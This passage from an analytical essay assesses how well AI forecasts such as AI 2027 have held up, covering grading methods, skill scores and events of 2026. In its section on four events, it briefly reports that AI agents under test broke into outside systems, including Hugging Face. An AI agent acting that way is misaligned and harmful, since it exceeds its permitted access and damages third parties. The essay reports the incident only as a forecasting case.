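The 104% needs a caveat, because the curve that the group originally published contained an error. Measured against that curve, the pace was 66%.

The 17% for uplift appears in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. The forecasters explained that it is so low because they had since decided that AI was speeding up research less at the start of 2025 than they had believed. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks AI speeds up research by 20% and expects 40% a year later, but better data revises these figures to 5% and 25%. The rise is 20 points in both cases. Measured from the original 20%, however, only 5 of the predicted 20 points have appeared, which is 25% of the predicted pace. A grader should therefore record errors about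 the present separately from errors about growth.

The overall figure of 65% also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. AI Futures Project averaged within each category first, so that compute would not dominate, and got results between 58% and 66%. That choice is defensible, but averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

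By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Kokotajlo used about 75%. The rise may be partly because the group had stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench.

The August update gives Nardo's argument some support. The group calls its forecast of how much the public would care about AI its "biggest predictive error", because the survey it had chosen showed no increase. In the scenario, China also brought its AI companies together under state direction by mid-2026, which had not happened. But the scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was roughly right, so the forecasters did better on China's technology than on its politics.

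*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, reports the opposite pattern. It follows 53 predictions from the scenario and rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track. Its author writes that most predictions about capabilities are late, while those about safety, security and governance are on time or early. The leading example of an early development is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before an AI in the scenario could do so.

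The contradiction between the tracker and Nardo is partly a matter of labels. Finding security flaws is a technical ability, so if a coder files it under technology, the tracker's best example becomes evidence for Nardo. The tracker's summary is also hard to reconcile with its own scores, which mark only four predictions as behind. Either few of the 53 predictions are about capabilities, or many of the late ones are among the 13 marked "emerging".

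### Technical errors by other forecasters

Nardo's claim is about people with a good record of forecasting AI's technical progress, which many forecasters don't have. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how well the best AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had found similar underestimates on three earlier tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

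A reader pointed out that this score came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. The advance was therefore smaller than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests, though the experts' forecast for 2026 was still much too low.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate technical progress. According to AI Futures Project, respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the result was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

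The clearest case of error gathering around one driver is technical. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model forecast advanced AI from spending, the price of computing power and algorithmic progress. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, judges that Cotra came close on spending and price. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years the difference compounds:

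at 30% a year: 1.3⁵ = 3.7-fold

at 200% a year: 3⁵ = 243-fold

The second figure is about 65 times the first, enough to outweigh good estimates of everything else. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about an easy task, where most of the simple improvements had already been made. She had also named algorithmic progress as the input she was least sure of. A coder would have marked this driver "varied with numbers", so a full column doesn't guarantee that its numbers are accurate.

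Grades for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, don't divide neatly by domain either. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fall behind, a claim about both technology and business.

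### Four events of 2026

Grading shows how well forecasters did on the variables they included. To look for omissions, an analyst can work backwards from events that affected AI development and check whether earlier forecasts had a variable for them. Four candidates from 2026 are:

- AI companies paused some training and held back some releases.
- AI agents under test broke into outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face.
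- Texas halted grid approvals for data centres.
- AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

The table lists forecasts that were made before these events and had a related variable. Several of the codes come from the earlier comparison of four forecasts.

| Event | Nearest variable in an earlier forecast | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses by developers | *AI 2027*: whether AI companies coordinate to slow down | Varied |
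| | AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 | Absent |
| Break-ins by agents | *AI 2027*: training for coding and web browsing also makes an AI a good hacker | Outcome |
| Texas halt | State of AI Report 2025: opposition to data centres | Outcome |
| | Epoch AI's *AI 2030*: supply of electricity | Held fixed as a cause |
| White House accord | LEAP's ninth survey: governments restrict a release on safety grounds | Outcome |
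| | Epoch AI's *AI 2030*: tighter regulation | Held fixed |

Each of the four subjects appeared somewhere in the forecasts but, as in that comparison, forecasters had mostly not estimated how any of them would change the pace of AI.

The entry for pauses follows Nardo, who describes *AI 2027* as having two sets of outcomes that depend on whether the companies coordinate. Coordination is close to what happened in 2026 but not the same, because one company can pause without an agreement. AI Futures Project dropped the variable from its later model. In its August update, the group explained that its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed none. A coder who relied on those materials would have recorded a driver that had little or no influence on the numbers.

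From August, the group's forecasts apply only if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible". This condition makes them clearer, but it also rules out slowdowns from pauses or regulation. If a government then slows AI down, the condition fails and the forecast can't be wrong. The group's updated model can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development, and the group published proposals for slowing AI in July and August. An analyst who collected only its forecasts of dates would miss this work on slowdowns.

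AI Futures Project partly anticipated AI's ability to carry out break-ins. In February, it judged that AI was very good at helping people hack, but that its skill when working alone was unclear. The effect of a break-in on AI development depends on who reacts. One commenter on the August update thought that most of the public had ignored or dismissed the Hugging Face incident, while governments and AI company staff took it seriously. If so, a single column for "public reaction" would have missed the reactions that mattered, those of governments and company staff.

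The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, came closest to predicting the Texas halt. It predicted in 2025 that opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. A year later it graded this as partly right, because opposition had become a major campaign issue but the November results were not yet in. However, the prediction is about voters, and a grid operator or regulator can stop approving connections for reasons unrelated to local opposition. A forecaster estimating how fast companies could add computing power would have needed a separate variable for the time it takes to connect a data centre to the grid.

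The accord is the hardest event to match to a forecast because LEAP asked about governments restricting a release, which is a stronger measure than a voluntary agreement. It would be generous to count that question as a forecast of the accord, but treating the accord as an omission would ignore the panel's work on a closely related question.

### What could produce the same pattern

Choosing events in hindsight favors memorable ones. Anyone who asks which surprises affected AI in 2026 will remember pauses and political agreements more easily than a year of ordinary chip deliveries. The four events above were chosen in this way, so they can show that a forecast omitted a variable, but not that forecasts omit political variables more often than technical ones.

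Grades may also depend more on a forecast's precision than on its domain. AI Futures Project found that events were moving at 65% of the pace set by its numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, while most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. Descriptions usually leave more room for a favourable reading than numbers, which can be wrong by a few points. The group admits that one passage it graded as accurate was already true when *AI 2027* came out. A fair comparison of domains would therefore compare precise political claims with equally precise technical ones. Readers can also persuade graders to change a verdict. In the discussion of *How did Leopold do?*, another evaluation of Aschenbrenner's essay, the grader softened the wording after a reader objected that an error of less than a factor of two was not so bad.

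The samples are small, and claims within a story depend on each other. In Kokotajlo's essay, AI propaganda and censorship push people towards separate versions of the internet. Propaganda fell short of the forecast, which removed much of the reason for the split, so several of the failed forecasts Nardo counted may amount to one mistake. The successful technical forecasts are also linked, because agents developed out of chatbots.

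Comparing accuracy across domains would take many claims, even if the claims were independent. Suppose forecasters got 8 of 10 technical claims right and 4 of 10 political ones. If domain made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 17% of the time. If they got 32 of 40 and 16 of 40 right, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

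Nardo offers further evidence that politics is making AI harder to predict. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which he wrote alone in a weekend, describes a single course of events over five years. *AI 2027* is less definite, although it took a team months and looked only two years ahead. Nardo attributes this difference to the growing importance of politics. But Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers more technological changes than the essay did, including AI that greatly speeds up its own development. That would make the scenario less certain even if politics had not become more important.

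A missed event also may not have changed the target. One participant in the discussion of the August update argued that AI doesn't progress faster or slower depending on whether the public knows about it. The group's biggest error may therefore have no bearing on its dates. Similarly, a pause of a few weeks at one company would hardly affect a forecast whose plausible dates span several years. The November update, which forecasts an intelligence explosion in 2027, comes after the year's pauses in AI Futures Project's list of posts. But if that forecast still assumes the fastest feasible progress, it leaves out the effect of any pause, so it can't show that the effect was small.

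The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Nardo's. Kokotajlo's political and cultural predictions did worse than his technical ones, but some of the largest errors by other forecasters were technical. The stronger reason to think forecasters neglect politics is that they rarely estimate how a political change would affect AI progress, whether or not they predict the change.

### A fairer test

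A better study would fix its list of events by rule before anyone looked at the forecasts. The list might include every AI story that led any of three named newspapers during the year, and every change above a set size in investment, chip supply or electricity. The study should also include predicted events that did not happen, such as the split in the internet. People who had not read the forecasts would then judge whether each event could have affected the forecast target, and by roughly how much.

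The graders shouldn't know who made a claim. Removing the name isn't enough for a famous text, because many graders would recognise *AI 2027* from "OpenBrain", its fictional company. The team could turn each claim into a neutral question, such as how much compute the largest training run of 2024 used. One person would find the answer from sources agreed in advance, and another would compare that answer with the forecast.

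Agreeing on sources matters even for simple numbers. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would be worth about $1 trillion in April 2026. In the discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters called this about right, based on private share prices. A reader who preferred announced valuations had a figure of only $852 billion for OpenAI.

The study also needs a fixed grading date. The *AI 2027 Update* (2026) from the forecasting company FutureSearch shows that some of the *AI 2027* forecasters moved towards later dates during 2025, closer to FutureSearch's own, then moved back in early 2026. Someone judging the dispute in January would have thought FutureSearch was winning, but by April the comparison looked different. As a useful safeguard, *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

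Larger sets of forecasts already exist. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Its scorecard labels predictions by domain, so an independent team could regrade them and compare accuracy in research and geopolitics. The team would also need to code how precisely each prediction was worded. For example, one prediction was that a Chinese AI lab would overtake American ones on "a major leaderboard", and the report counted it as right when a Chinese model led a single ranking for web development.

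Finally, each forecast needs a simple baseline, because some claims are much easier than others. The plainest baseline is that nothing changes. For numerical forecasts, the comparison can take the form of a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / baseline error)

A skill score above zero means the forecaster beat the baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, *AI 2027* missed by 10.5 points, while assuming no change from 72% would have missed by 2.5, so its skill score is −3.2. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the median LEAP expert was about 19 points too low. A forecast that AI would still solve one problem in 15 would have been about 27 points too low, so the expert beat the baseline with a skill score of about 0.3.

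For political claims, a prediction market can be a second baseline. On Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, traders gave a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research. This suggests that outsiders could see the scenario's claim about China was unlikely, though the traders had more recent information than its writers. A "no change" forecast would also have been right about China, and about the internet not fragmenting, but it would have missed the pauses, the break-ins, the Texas halt and the accord. A study that used it as the only baseline would therefore reward forecasters for ignoring politics in years without major political change.
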